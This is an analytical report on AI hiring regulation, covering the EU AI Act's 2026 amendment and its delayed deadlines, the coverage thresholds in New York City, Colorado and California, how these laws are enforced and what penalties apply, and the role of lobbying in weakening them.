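The member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May. Parliament's committees backed it by 93 to 4 on 2 June, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full chamber passed it on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, mostly because far more members abstained, for reasons that are not clear from the totals.

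The Council adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 29 June. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. If the vote had been delayed until after the summer break, the original duties would have begun on 2 August with one newly published standard, no final guidelines and, in many countries, no clear regulator.

Legislators moved the dates because standards were missing, but that does not explain all the other changes in the amendment. The amendment is part of a wider campaign to lighten EU regulation, which EU leaders had called for. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission has proposed ten "omnibus" packages since February 2025, including ones on farming, chemicals and defence. Legislators would probably have considered some cuts to the AI Act even if the standards had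 arrived on time.

### The new timetable

| Duties | Original start | Present start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the worst practices; staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Began on time |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Began on time |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Began on time, with one exception in the next row |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
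| Ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | Not in the original act | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The transparency duties that did start in August 2026 are largely unchanged from the 2024 law, according to the law firm Morais Leitão (2026). They do little for the rejected call-centre applicant, because the employer's duty to tell her that software is assessing her belongs to the high-risk rules, which do not apply until December 2027.

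### Cuts, additions and duties left alone

For hiring tools, the main requirements on both the vendor and the employer survived. The larger cuts help manufacturers and smaller firms.

| Change in the 2026 amendment | Effect on duties |
|---|---|
| AI in machinery moves from the AI Act's direct rules to the EU's machinery law | Reduced, with replacement requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Narrower definition of a "safety component", which helps to decide whether AI in a product is high-risk | Reduced |
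| Commission to limit specific duties where product law protects people equally well | May be reduced |
| Firms must support their staff's AI literacy, but need not ensure a sufficient level | Reduced |
| Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for mid-sized firms | Reduced |
| Shorter registration form for systems that providers judge to be exempt from the high-risk category | Reduced |
| Two new bans on sexual content | Added |
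| Firms must give documents and test access to customers that turn their system into a high-risk one, with fines for refusal | Strengthened |
| Direct supervision of some systems by the Commission's AI Office | Enforcement strengthened |
| Core requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems | Unchanged, apart from the date |

The cut for machinery is smaller than it looks because the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law that give a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. These requirements must apply by the same date as the rules for other products. If the Commission does this well, a maker of AI-controlled presses will have similar duties under a different law. If the Commission is late, there will be a gap in coverage. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an independent guide to the amendment, describes the move as the larger of the amendment's two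 changes to other laws. The other concerns aviation.

The change to fines matters more to a mid-sized vendor. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mid-sized firms will now face whichever is lower, so the maximum for a firm with a turnover of €100 million falls from €15 million to €3 million.

The new bans followed a scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok. They cover any system designed to make such material. They also cover a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material with it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

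The AI Office gains sole authority over systems that a firm builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. If the developer of a large language model sold a hiring tool built on that model, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while national authorities would supervise the employers that bought the tool.

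Another change could help applicants. EU data protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which makes it hard to check whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently. The amendment lets employers as well as vendors use such data to detect and correct bias if nothing else would work, provided they protect it, keep it from others and delete it afterwards. Employers may now run a test like New York's bias audit by race, but the change doesn't require them to.

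The amendment weakened firms' duty on staff AI literacy, which had already applied for almost eighteen months. The Commission had wanted to go further and replace it with a duty on itself and member states to encourage training. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the same independent guide, says the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, which is nearly right apart from this change.

### Older systems may escape for longer

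The postponement also affects AI systems that firms put on sale before the new start date. Under the AI Act, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules begin. Legislators included this exemption in 2024, but its cut-off date moved with the start date.

Suppose the vendor launches a new version of the call-centre software in March 2027. Under the original timetable, that version would have had to meet every high-risk requirement before its first sale. Because the launch now falls before the cut-off of 2 December 2027, the vendor can keep selling the same version to new customers after that date without meeting the requirements, and the employers that use it are exempt too. The exemption has no end date for private firms, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

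The effect of this exemption depends on how often vendors change their products. Hiring software rarely stays the same for years, and a vendor that retrains its model could lose the exemption. But it is unsettled which updates count as significant changes, and vendors have an incentive to call theirs small. For software that does stay the same, the sixteen-month delay can become a permanent exemption, so it narrows the law as well as postponing it.

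Legislators could have avoided this by moving the start date and leaving the cut-off at 2 August 2026. Vendors that launched systems between the two dates would have had until December 2027 to comply.

### The case for and against the delay

Industry mainly argued that firms cannot follow standards that do not exist. *AI omnibus* (2026), a February paper by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, said the need for a delay was widely acknowledged because standards, guidance and several national authorities were not ready. It also called on legislators to simplify the rules. The Commission, the Council and most of Parliament accepted the argument for a delay.

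Some evidence on cost supports those who favoured a delay. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to comply with parts of the act early, and got 44 responses. A fifth of those who answered the question expected compliance to cost at least 80 per cent more without standards or similar tools, and about a quarter expected 20 to 50 per cent more. The sample was small and the companies had an interest in the answer. Still, thousands of firms would plausibly spend more if each had to invent its own method for testing bias.

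However, the standards are voluntary, and the act's requirements have been public since 2024. A vendor did not need a European standard to find out that its software passed 28 women for every 40 men. When standards are missing, the act also lets the Commission write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of compliance. The amending regulation lists these specifications among the things that were late, so the Commission was asking for more time partly because it had not done its own work.

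Consumer associations, some standards bodies and members of the public opposed a delay, telling the Commission that it could discourage firms from investing in compliance. Trade unions and other campaign groups warned more generally against weakening the act's protections. A firm that hired staff and rebuilt its documentation for August 2026 has spent money that a slower competitor could put off spending for sixteen months. Member states that missed their own deadline also got more time.

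The delay also leaves people affected by the software with less protection. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant in Paris has to rely on discrimination law and data protection law. Data protection law lets her ask for a person to review a decision that software made alone, but neither law requires the vendor to check its tool for bias before selling it.

The case for some delay was strong by October 2025, because the standards bodies were aiming to finish their work after the rules were due to begin. Starting on time would have put firms under duties that many countries had no authority to enforce. This lack of readiness does not justify the lower fines or the later cut-off for existing systems, because neither helps a firm that is waiting for a standard.

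The same problem could arise with the new date. If CEN and CENELEC finish the standards by their target of late 2026, the Commission will have about eleven months to review and list them before the rules for hiring tools begin. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, which could leave vendors three months to use it before the rules begin.

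The dates are now fixed, so the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready, unless Parliament and the Council change the law again. The last change took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another postponement by about the end of March 2027.

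## How do definitions decide which tools a law covers?

Each of these laws covers software only if it affects a decision strongly enough, but the threshold varies widely. In the EU, software that scores job applicants counts as high-risk whatever the recruiter does with the score. In California, an employer can keep the same software outside the rules by having a competent person properly review every applicant. Firms fight hard over the threshold because they owe none of the duties if their software falls below it. It was one of the two main disputes when New York City wrote its rules, and the Colorado Department of Law reported in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) that many commenters had asked for rules on it before the department drafted any.

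### Five thresholds

New York City's law covers a tool if an employer uses its score, ranking or other simplified output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the output alone, weighting it above every other criterion or using it to overrule other conclusions. Because the second test compares weights, the law covers a score that counts for 16 per cent of a decision if seven other criteria count for 12 per cent each, but not a score that counts for 49 per cent if an interview counts for 51.

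Colorado's 2024 act defined a "substantial factor" as something an AI system generated that helped make a consequential decision and could change the outcome. Despite its name, the factor did not have to be large. A score that a recruiter only glanced at would have qualified, since it could have changed her mind. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework to Replace* describes the replacement phrase, "materially influence", as a higher bar.

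Under Colorado's 2026 act, software materially influences a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending people. The act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft material for human review.

California's privacy rules, which the regulator cut back before adopting them, apply when software "substantially replaces" human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, that means the business makes the decision without "human involvement", which requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also apply only to businesses above a certain size, such as those with annual revenue of about $28 million or the personal data of 100,000 consumers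 or households, while Colorado's act has no size limit.

The EU starts from a list of uses, which includes filtering and evaluating job applicants. A provider can claim an exemption if its tool poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited jobs: a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, detecting departures from past decision patterns, or preparing for someone else's assessment. A tool that profiles people never qualifies. EU law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work.

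### One tool and 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at the call centre and the software scores all of them. The recruiter reads the 50 highest-scoring files and rejects the other 950 applicants without reading theirs. Suppose the employer then has the recruiter read all 1,000 files, with each score on the screen beside the CV.

| Regime | Does it apply if the recruiter rejects 950 people unread? | Does it apply if she reads every file with the score in view? |
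|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes | Unclear; depends on the weight she gives the score |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Yes, on the August drafts | Presumably yes, but the employer can try to prove otherwise |
| California | Yes, if the employer is large enough | No, if her review meets the three-part test |
| EU | Yes | Yes |

All five tests give a clear answer when the recruiter rejects 950 applications unread, because the score alone decided the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* include a very similar case, in which an employer uses software to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interview and owes information about the tool to all 77 who missed out.

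In its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), however, SIFMA, the trade association for American securities firms and asset managers, asked Colorado to declare that software does not materially influence a decision when it sorts applications for human review. That is plausible for the 50 people whose files the recruiter opens, but it can't apply to the other 950, because no human made a decision about them.

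Once the recruiter reads every file, the five regimes differ on whether the law covers the tool. EU law still covers it, because the EU test depends on what the vendor built the tool to do. Scoring each applicant out of 100 is profiling, so calling the tool "preparatory" does not exempt it. This rule is clear, but it imposes the full set of duties on the vendor even if every recruiter ignores the scores. EU law is less clear about tools that score nobody. Software that converts CVs into a common format should qualify for the exemption, while software that highlights "promising" phrases might not.

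New York's test depends on how much the score counted, which the recruiter probably doesn't know. She reads a CV, sees a score of 58 and forms an impression, and nobody can say whether the score counted for 30 per cent of it or 60. A written policy of equal weight would settle the matter in the employer's favour, if the recruiter really followed it. The same policy might not help in Colorado. In one example from the August draft rules, an employer gives a software score the same weight as its interviewers' scores and still has to explain the software's role to the candidate it rejected.

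In California, whether the law covers the tool depends on how carefully the recruiter reviews each file. If she gets through 1,000 files in an eight-hour day, she spends an average of less than 30 seconds on each. She may know how to interpret the score and have the authority to ignore it, but she has probably not analysed the other relevant information. The test sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would have to argue from her records that she had not done so.

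### Colorado's two standards

Which tools Colorado's law covers depends on rules the attorney general has not finished. In August his department published two possible standards for "materially influence" and asked the public to choose between them. The standards differ on when a factor is small enough to be "de minimis".

Under the stricter proposal, Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it does not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under the more lenient Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may not be one if other factors played a "significantly larger role". If a software score counts for 30 per cent of a decision and an interview for 70, the law would almost certainly cover the tool under Standard 1 but probably not under Standard 2.

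The lenient standard therefore reuses the phrase "substantial factor" from the 2024 act but reverses its effect. In 2024 the phrase covered any output that could have altered the decision, whereas now it would exclude an output that did alter the decision, as long as something else mattered much more. The standard also fits poorly with the statute, because few people would call 30 per cent of a decision trivial. The act expressly lets the department clarify the phrase with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators", but a court could decide that the lenient standard goes beyond clarifying.

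Because investigators cannot see what was in a recruiter's mind, the department would presume material influence under both proposals if the software produced a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about the person, the decision-maker saw it or the employer used it to screen what she saw, and the outcome was consistent with it. The call-centre recruiter saw the applicant's score of 58 and rejected the applicant, so the employer would have to show that the score did not materially influence the decision. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advised employers to expect coverage under either standard if a tool ranks or scores people.

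The presumption also covers opinions that the software generates in words. If its summary of a recorded interview describes the applicant as "hesitant", that characterisation counts as an output. If the summary only lists her previous jobs, the exclusion for summarising tools should apply.

How an employer can rebut the presumption matters more than who initially falls under it. Under the strict standard, the employer could show that the recruiter had recorded her own judgement before the score became available, had never looked at the score, or had decided against it. It could also show that she had consistently applied some other documented cut-off, such as a minimum grade average, or offer other persuasive evidence of independent judgement. The employer would struggle to meet this standard if the score was on the recruiter's screen from the start, but it could easily fix that by hiding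 the score until she has entered her decision.

Under the lenient standard, the employer would have to show that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial other information, that this information was consistent with the outcome, and that she had the authority and subject knowledge to decide for herself. It wouldn't matter that she saw the 58 first. If the applicant's CV shows no customer-service experience, it is consistent with a rejection. But when 1,000 people compete for 50 interviews, almost every CV contains some reason for a rejection, so almost any rejection would meet the consistency condition.

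Business groups backed the lenient standard. CCIA, a technology trade association, had complained in July in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) that "non-de minimis" set a much lower threshold than California's. SIFMA wanted to loosen the lenient standard further, so that a factor could be de minimis if other factors played a significant role, even if that role was not significantly larger. Under that wording, a score that counted for 60 per cent of a decision might be "de minimis" because an interview counted for the other 40.

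The department's revised draft of 6 October adopted the lenient standard, which the US Chamber of Commerce had recommended. According to the Chamber's Crenshaw, the draft kept the presumption and added two ways to rebut it: consistently applied hard cut-offs and other evidence from the time of the decision.

In the August text, a cut-off had to rest on something other than the software's output. If the final rule dropped that limit, an employer that rejected everyone who scored below 70 could argue that it had merely applied a hard cut-off, and even the clearest case would become doubtful. The Chamber has asked the department to go further and exclude tools that apply thresholds or "if-then" rules set by people. That is reasonable for a program that checks whether an applicant holds a driving licence, but much less so when a person chose the number 70 and a model produced the scores.

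### Does agreement show influence?

The Chamber still objects mainly to the presumption itself. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, argued in September that a correlation between the software's output and the decision does not establish causation. In October, Crenshaw added that the presumption "penalizes accuracy", because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the right answer will often agree with an accurate tool. The Chamber wants the department to delete the condition that the outcome be consistent with the output, and instead base the test on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent review.

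Some arithmetic supports the Chamber. Suppose the recruiter ignores the scores and her judgements are unrelated to them. If she rejects 950 of the 1,000 applicants, about 902 of those she rejects will be outside the software's top 50 by chance alone. The presumption would apply to roughly 95 per cent of her rejections even though the scores affected none of them. When an employer rejects nearly everyone, agreement with the software on who to reject is very weak evidence that the software influenced the decisions.

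The presumption is still defensible because it decides who has to produce the evidence. The employer knows when the recruiter opened each file and what she wrote. It can also have her judge 100 files without scores and compare the results with her usual decisions. The rejected applicant and the attorney general can do none of this. If the Chamber prevailed, the attorney general would have to prove that a score swayed a recruiter, using records that the employer controls and may not have kept.

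An employer that fails to rebut the presumption owes the act's ordinary duties, such as explaining the rejection. It isn't fined for having an accurate tool, so the word "penalizes" is also an overstatement. Under the lenient standard, a serious human review is the employer's best way to rebut the presumption. This gives employers a reason to keep people reviewing decisions, an incentive the Chamber worries they will lose.

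Consumer groups focused on other gaps. In their *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), filed in July before the two standards existed, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay supported the act's definition of "materially influence" and asked the department to read "consequential decision" broadly. Their examples included rankings for layoffs, eligibility for remote work, placement in advanced school courses and risk scores for drivers. They also wanted the rules to make clear that an employer cannot use the exclusion for summarising tools if it asks ChatGPT to score applicants. They argued that the law should still cover a decision when a person acts as a final "rubber stamp".

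They were less satisfied by the hearing on 26 October, when Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

### The nominal reviewer

A law that stops applying when a person is sufficiently involved in a decision gives employers a reason to involve someone, and the quickest way to do that is a review that changes nothing. The call-centre recruiter needs a little over four hours if she opens each of the 1,000 files for 15 seconds and clicks "reject", compared with 83 hours if she spends five minutes on each. An employer that can get the same exemption either way will be tempted to choose the quicker review, especially if it would otherwise need a bias audit that it may have to publish.

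Nobody seems to have counted the firms that have added a human reviewer to avoid being covered. Most of the New York employers that answered researchers said the law did not apply to them, but some may have used no software at all. Adding a reviewer can also help applicants, who may gain more from having a competent recruiter read every file carefully than from a notice about software.

Regulators therefore try to define the reviewer so that a nominal one does not count. California's test and Colorado's lenient standard both require the reviewer to understand the subject, look at other information and have real authority. Authority is the easiest of these to provide on paper. SIFMA's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations Document for the Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* proposed that software should not count as a material influence if a qualified reviewer "meaningfully considers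 and can override" its output. A recruiter who could overrule the software but has agreed with it 1,000 times in a row might pass that test.

A different part of Colorado's August draft was much tougher on human review. A rejected applicant who asks for a review would get a reviewer who did not make the original decision and, whenever feasible, does not work under the person who did. The employer would have to train the reviewer, protect her from retaliation and keep automated decision tools out of the review. It would also have to keep a record of her identity, the times of the review, the evidence available to her and her written reasons.

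None of that applied to the recruiter whose involvement takes a tool outside the law. Under the August proposals, an employer would therefore have needed a more careful review to satisfy one applicant than to avoid its duties to all 1,000 applicants. The department could close much of this gap by requiring employers that rely on human review to show when the recruiter opened each file, what she read and what she concluded before she saw the score.

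Crenshaw objects that the requirements for reviews after a rejection go beyond the statute. Some of the Chamber's examples are persuasive: a small firm may have no second person qualified to review a specialist hire, and a large one may find it very expensive to review thousands of rejections without software. SIFMA argues that competence and authority should matter more than organisational separation, and that existing business records should be enough. These objections are weaker against requiring records from firms that want to stay outside the act. Such a firm is asking for an exemption, and if its recruiter reads the files, the log should already exist or be easy to create.

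The EU has less need for such rules in hiring, because its law still covers a scoring tool when a human reviews the results. Adding a reviewer is part of complying with the employer's duty of oversight. A firm that wants to avoid the duties has to change the software, for example by buying a tool that sorts applications by date without evaluating the candidates.

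## What does it take to enforce these laws?

Fines deter employers only if someone is likely to notice a violation and pursue it. New York City could fine an employer several hundred thousand dollars for using unaudited software for a year, and Colorado could charge millions for a batch of missing explanations. But applicants cannot see the software that scores them, and legislators gave the agencies in New York and Colorado almost no money to look for it.

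### Penalties and cure periods

| | Illinois video interview act | New York City Local Law 144 | Colorado's 2026 act | EU high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | None named | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Attorney general only | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems |
| Maximum penalty | None | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for later ones | $20,000 per violation | For most breaches, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
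| How violations add up | Not applicable | Unaudited use by the day; missing notices by the person | By the consumer or transaction | One fine, based partly on duration and number of people affected |
| Cure period | None | None | 60 days, until 1 January 2030; none required for knowing or repeated violations | No fixed period |
| Private right of action | None stated | None created; other suits still possible | None created; other suits still possible | None; people can complain to an authority |
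| Registration or reporting | Yearly race and ethnicity figures from employers that rely solely on the software | Audit summary on the employer's website; no filing with the city | None for firms | Providers register systems in an EU database |

In New York, notifying candidates is the cheapest duty to meet, but neglecting it can bring the largest fines. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) makes each day of unaudited use a separate violation, and does the same for each failure to notify a candidate. Fines are up to $500 for each violation on the first day and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Suppose the call-centre employer uses its software on 250 days a year and four city residents apply each day. A year of unaudited use could cost 500 + 249 × 1,500 = $374,000. A year without notices could cost 4 × 500 + 996 × 1,500 = $1,496,000, although the notice can be a few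 lines on a careers page.

Colorado's potential fines are even larger. A breach of the 2026 act counts as a deceptive trade practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, where each affected consumer can be a separate violation. An employer that rejected 950 people without explanation could owe up to $19 million.

The cure period removes most of that risk. If the attorney general thinks the employer can repair the breach, the office must first send a notice of violation, and the employer could then send 950 late explanations. An employer that deliberately waits for the notice takes a bigger chance, because the attorney general does not have to offer a cure period for a knowing violation. But the attorney general would have to show what the employer knew, probably from internal emails.

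The 2024 act had no fixed cure period. A firm that found and fixed its own violation had a defence, but it had to prove that it qualified, according to the text on FindLaw. Under the replacement, the state takes the first step instead of the firm.

Colorado's cure period and the attorney general's duty to report on enforcement each year are in the same subsection, which will be repealed on 1 January 2030. The report must count the suits filed, the cure periods offered and the cure periods that firms failed to meet. Legislators will receive it only in January 2028 and January 2029, and there may be little to count in the first report because of the court order in the xAI case. When the rules become stricter in 2030, the attorney general will no longer have to publish these figures.

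### Finding a breach that applicants cannot see

New York's agency relies on complaints to enforce other laws too, and for some of them this works. Hearing Hearings' *FY 2027 Preliminary Budget Hearing*, a summary of a Council hearing in early 2026, reports 525 complaints in 2025 under the city's protected time off law, which covers leave for reasons such as illness. The agency opened 305 investigations and collected $4.5 million for workers. Workers can report these violations because they know when a manager has refused them a sick day, but a rejected job applicant knows only that she didn't get an interview.

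Inspections work where an inspector can see the violation. The same summary lists 24 inspectors assigned to tobacco and 4,742 tobacco and e-cigarette violations in 2025. A tobacco inspector can walk into a shop and look at the shelf behind the counter. Hiring software isn't on display, so an inspector has to choose an employer, ask what it uses and probably watch a demonstration.

The department therefore needs to know which employers to check. Suppose 2,000 employers in the city use covered tools without an audit, and the department wants each to have a 5 per cent chance of being checked each year. If it knows who they are, it needs 100 checks, about a twelfth of the 1,230 investigations it conducted in 2025. If only one in ten of the employers it contacts uses an unaudited tool, it needs 1,000.

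Inspectors can find some of the companies to check in a register. Before selling a high-risk hiring tool in the EU, the provider will have to enter it in a database and list the countries where it is on sale. Providers that consider their tool exempt will also have to register, in a shorter form. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement, but legislators refused, according to Cooley. Inspectors will therefore be able to look up vendors that claim the exemption and check whether they qualify. In New York, an employer that decides its software is not an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) does not have to tell anyone.

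The EU database will not list private employers, so an inspector would have to get customers' names from the vendor. New York could do the same without a register. WilmerHale notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power covers Local Law 144, as seems likely, the department could ask the largest vendors which employers in the city use their tools. Vendors might resist, since the law places no duties on them, but a few requests could identify more users than years of waiting for complaints.

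Mandatory filings work badly when they require firms to report bad news about themselves. Illinois asked employers for figures that could show their own bias and received nothing for three years. Colorado's 2024 act required firms to report discrimination they had discovered, which gave cautious firms a reason not to test for it. It might work better to require every employer above a certain size to state once a year whether software scores its applicants. An employer could then hide a covered tool only by filing a false statement. None of the four laws requires this annual filing.

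### Is it cheaper to ignore the law?

An employer that cared only about money would skip any audit that cost more than the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The maximum fine for a year of unaudited use in New York is $374,000, so with a 1 per cent chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most $3,740.

If an audit costs $20,000 and the city charges the maximum fine for every day, $374,000 in total, an employer breaks even by skipping the audit when the chance of being caught is about 5.3 per cent. At the minimum rate for later violations, the total fine falls to about $125,000 and the break-even chance rises to 16 per cent. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent, the city would need a fine of about $2 million to deter the employer, or $8,000 a day, more than five times the present maximum.

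The chance of detecting an employer that published nothing has probably been well below 1 per cent. The 32 companies the department checked had all published something, so posting an audit made a check more likely.

The same employer could owe another $1.5 million for missing notices. At a 1 per cent chance of detection, the combined expected fine is about $18,700, close to the $20,000 price of the audit. An employer can avoid most of that expected fine by posting the notice, but applicants would then learn from it that they have something to complain about.

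Employers also have reasons to comply besides fines. The employers that Columbia News Service found avoiding the tools may have worried about their reputation or preferred to obey the law. Customers can also demand audits, which is probably why some vendors published theirs though no law required it.

Pooling data also lowers the price of an audit for each employer. If 100 employers that use the same product contribute data to one $20,000 audit, each pays $200, which is worth paying if the chance of being caught without an audit is at least about one in 1,900. Price can hardly be the main obstacle for those employers.

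Discrimination suits are the largest factor left out so far, and they can encourage or discourage compliance. An audit can warn an employer about a biased tool before thousands of applicants have a claim, but publishing a poor result gives those applicants evidence. Higher fines would persuade an employer to publish a poor result only if they outweighed the cost of a lawsuit. Legal protection for employers who publish and then fix the problem might do more.

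### Who does the work?

Colorado gave its attorney general no extra money in 2024 to enforce its algorithmic decision law. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) estimated that the office's workload would "minimally increase" and that it could review complaints and receive developers' reports of discrimination within its existing budget. The note assumed that firms would obey the law when it estimated the number of court cases.

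The state's courts read the same act very differently. The Judicial Department assumed that the act covered any work done inside a computer system, and estimated that it would need 7.6 extra staff and about $674,000 in the first year to comply, mostly in the probation service. The analysts rejected that reading as too broad. Even so, the department had asked for these staff just to follow the act, while the office in charge of enforcing it across the whole economy received none.

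Colorado's 2026 act came with $46,190, enough to fund 0.4 of an assistant attorney general for one year to write the rules. The first estimate was $100,403 and 0.8 of a post, but Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) reports that it fell after the Department of Law supplied new information. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) shows no money or staff after that first year, when the attorney general is supposed to be enforcing the rules. Complaints about hiring software will compete with every other complaint about deceptive business practices.

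New York's former commissioner, Mayuga, mentioned no staff assigned to Local Law 144 when she testified in 2025. According to the hearing summary, the whole department had about 387 people on its own work in January 2026, including about 40 enforcement lawyers, 18 of them in worker protection. By comparison, the city's budget office estimated that a law protecting ride-hailing drivers from losing their accounts would need 170 new posts.

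New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's law on automated hiring tools, has other cases that do more for the people it protects. Its settlement with Starbucks over work schedules was worth $38.9 million. The main sanction under the hiring law, Local Law 144, is a fine that goes to the city rather than the rejected applicant. A commissioner with 40 lawyers could reasonably assign them to unpaid wage cases first.

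The department's budget may not be growing as fast as its plans. Documented's *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* reports that the mayor's 2027 plan exceeds the $75 million the city first adopted for 2026, but that the city later raised the 2026 figure to more than $85.5 million. The city could also add to the 2027 budget during the year.

The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, far more than any American agency has for a law of this kind. Those staff also oversee general-purpose AI models, however, and a call-centre vendor will usually answer to a national authority rather than to the AI Office. Many EU countries were late in naming those authorities.

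### Should applicants be able to sue?

Private lawsuits could pay for investigative work that these budgets don't cover. A court can make an employer hand over documents, and a class action lets one applicant sue on behalf of thousands who never suspected a violation. Lawyers would also have a financial reason to look for violations. At the *Null Compliance* limit of 30 minutes per employer, checking its 391 employers would take less than 200 hours, a modest investment for a law firm that hopes to represent 1,000 applicants with a fixed claim of $1,000 each.

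According to Fisher Phillips, bills in the New York State legislature would let applicants and employees sue the developers and vendors of algorithmic decision tools, as well as the employers that use them.

Opponents argue that these suits punish technical breaches. Suppose the call-centre employer uses fair software but forgets to post its notice. Nobody loses a job because of the omission, yet the employer faces a $1 million claim and may settle because a trial would cost too much. Biometric privacy suits in Illinois show that this danger is real, since fixed damages for each fingerprint scan could have ruined an employer before legislators limited them in 2024.

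The argument is strong against damages that multiply with every scan or every day, and weaker against a single modest sum for each person. Notice also matters because without it an applicant has no reason to ask whether the software treated her fairly. The opponents have a better case on bias audits, because the rules on what counts as a good audit are unsettled and an employer can get one wrong in good faith.

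A cure period for private suits would protect careless employers, but it would also remove law firms' incentive to look for violations. A firm that spent 200 hours finding missing notices would earn nothing if every employer could post one within 60 days and owe no damages. Limiting the cure period to an employer's first breach would have the same effect on most searches, since few employers would have been caught before.

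In New York and Colorado, only the government can enforce the new duties, but applicants keep their existing right to sue over discrimination. In Colorado the two kinds of enforcement could reinforce each other, because a letter telling the rejected applicant that software scored her 58 would give her a reason to consult a lawyer. But she cannot sue to make the employer send the letter. Only the attorney general can enforce that duty, and the extra funding for doing so covers less than half a post and is due to end in June 2027.

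## How much did lobbying matter, and how much did flaws in the laws?

Flaws in the laws gave legislators in Colorado and the EU good reasons to reopen them, but lobbying probably had more influence than the flaws did on what they removed. School executives, mayors and the attorney general who would have enforced Colorado's 2024 act, none of whom sell software, all asked for changes. Yet legislators cut more than the attorney general had asked them to. Neither explanation fits New York City's law well, because nobody has amended its main duties, but few employers publish audits.

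### What political scientists would expect

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. Suppose a testing duty costs the call-centre vendor $200,000 a year and is worth $2 a year to each of 500,000 job seekers. Together they gain $1 million a year, but none of them will spend an afternoon lobbying for $2, while the vendor can sensibly pay a lobbyist $50,000. If Olson is right, firms should win most of these contests.

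James Q. Wilson's work helps explain why such laws pass. In *Political Organizations* (1973), he sorted policies by whether a few people or many bear the costs and enjoy the benefits. A law that helps many people at the expense of a few usually needs a determined sponsor, whom Wilson later called a policy entrepreneur, and often a scandal. Once the law passes, the sponsor and the public turn to other things while the firms that bear its costs stay focused on it. Wilson would therefore expect a law like Colorado's to pass while attention is high and weaken later.

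George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. If he is right, an agency that writes detailed rules is likely to side with the firms it regulates.

"Congressional Oversight Overlooked" (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, contrasts two ways legislators supervise agencies. They can use "police patrols", inspecting an agency's work regularly, or "fire alarms", waiting for citizens and organised groups to complain. Legislators prefer fire alarms because they take less time and effort. However, people can't complain about breaches they can't see, so weak enforcement of a law whose breaches are hidden could last for years.

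Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky thought that a policy could fail without any opponents. *Implementation* (1973), their study of a popular federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, describes how the programme stalled because so many separate actors had to agree. If each of the 27 EU countries had an independent 95 per cent chance of naming its AI authorities on time, the chance that all 27 would do so would be only about 25 per cent. This calculation overstates the problem, since a late country can catch up, but it gives a reason to expect delay wherever a law needs many approvals.

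The alternative explanation to lobbying is that legislators wrote flawed laws, noticed the flaws and corrected them. If so, people with no money at stake should also have asked for the changes, and the changes should fix those flaws.

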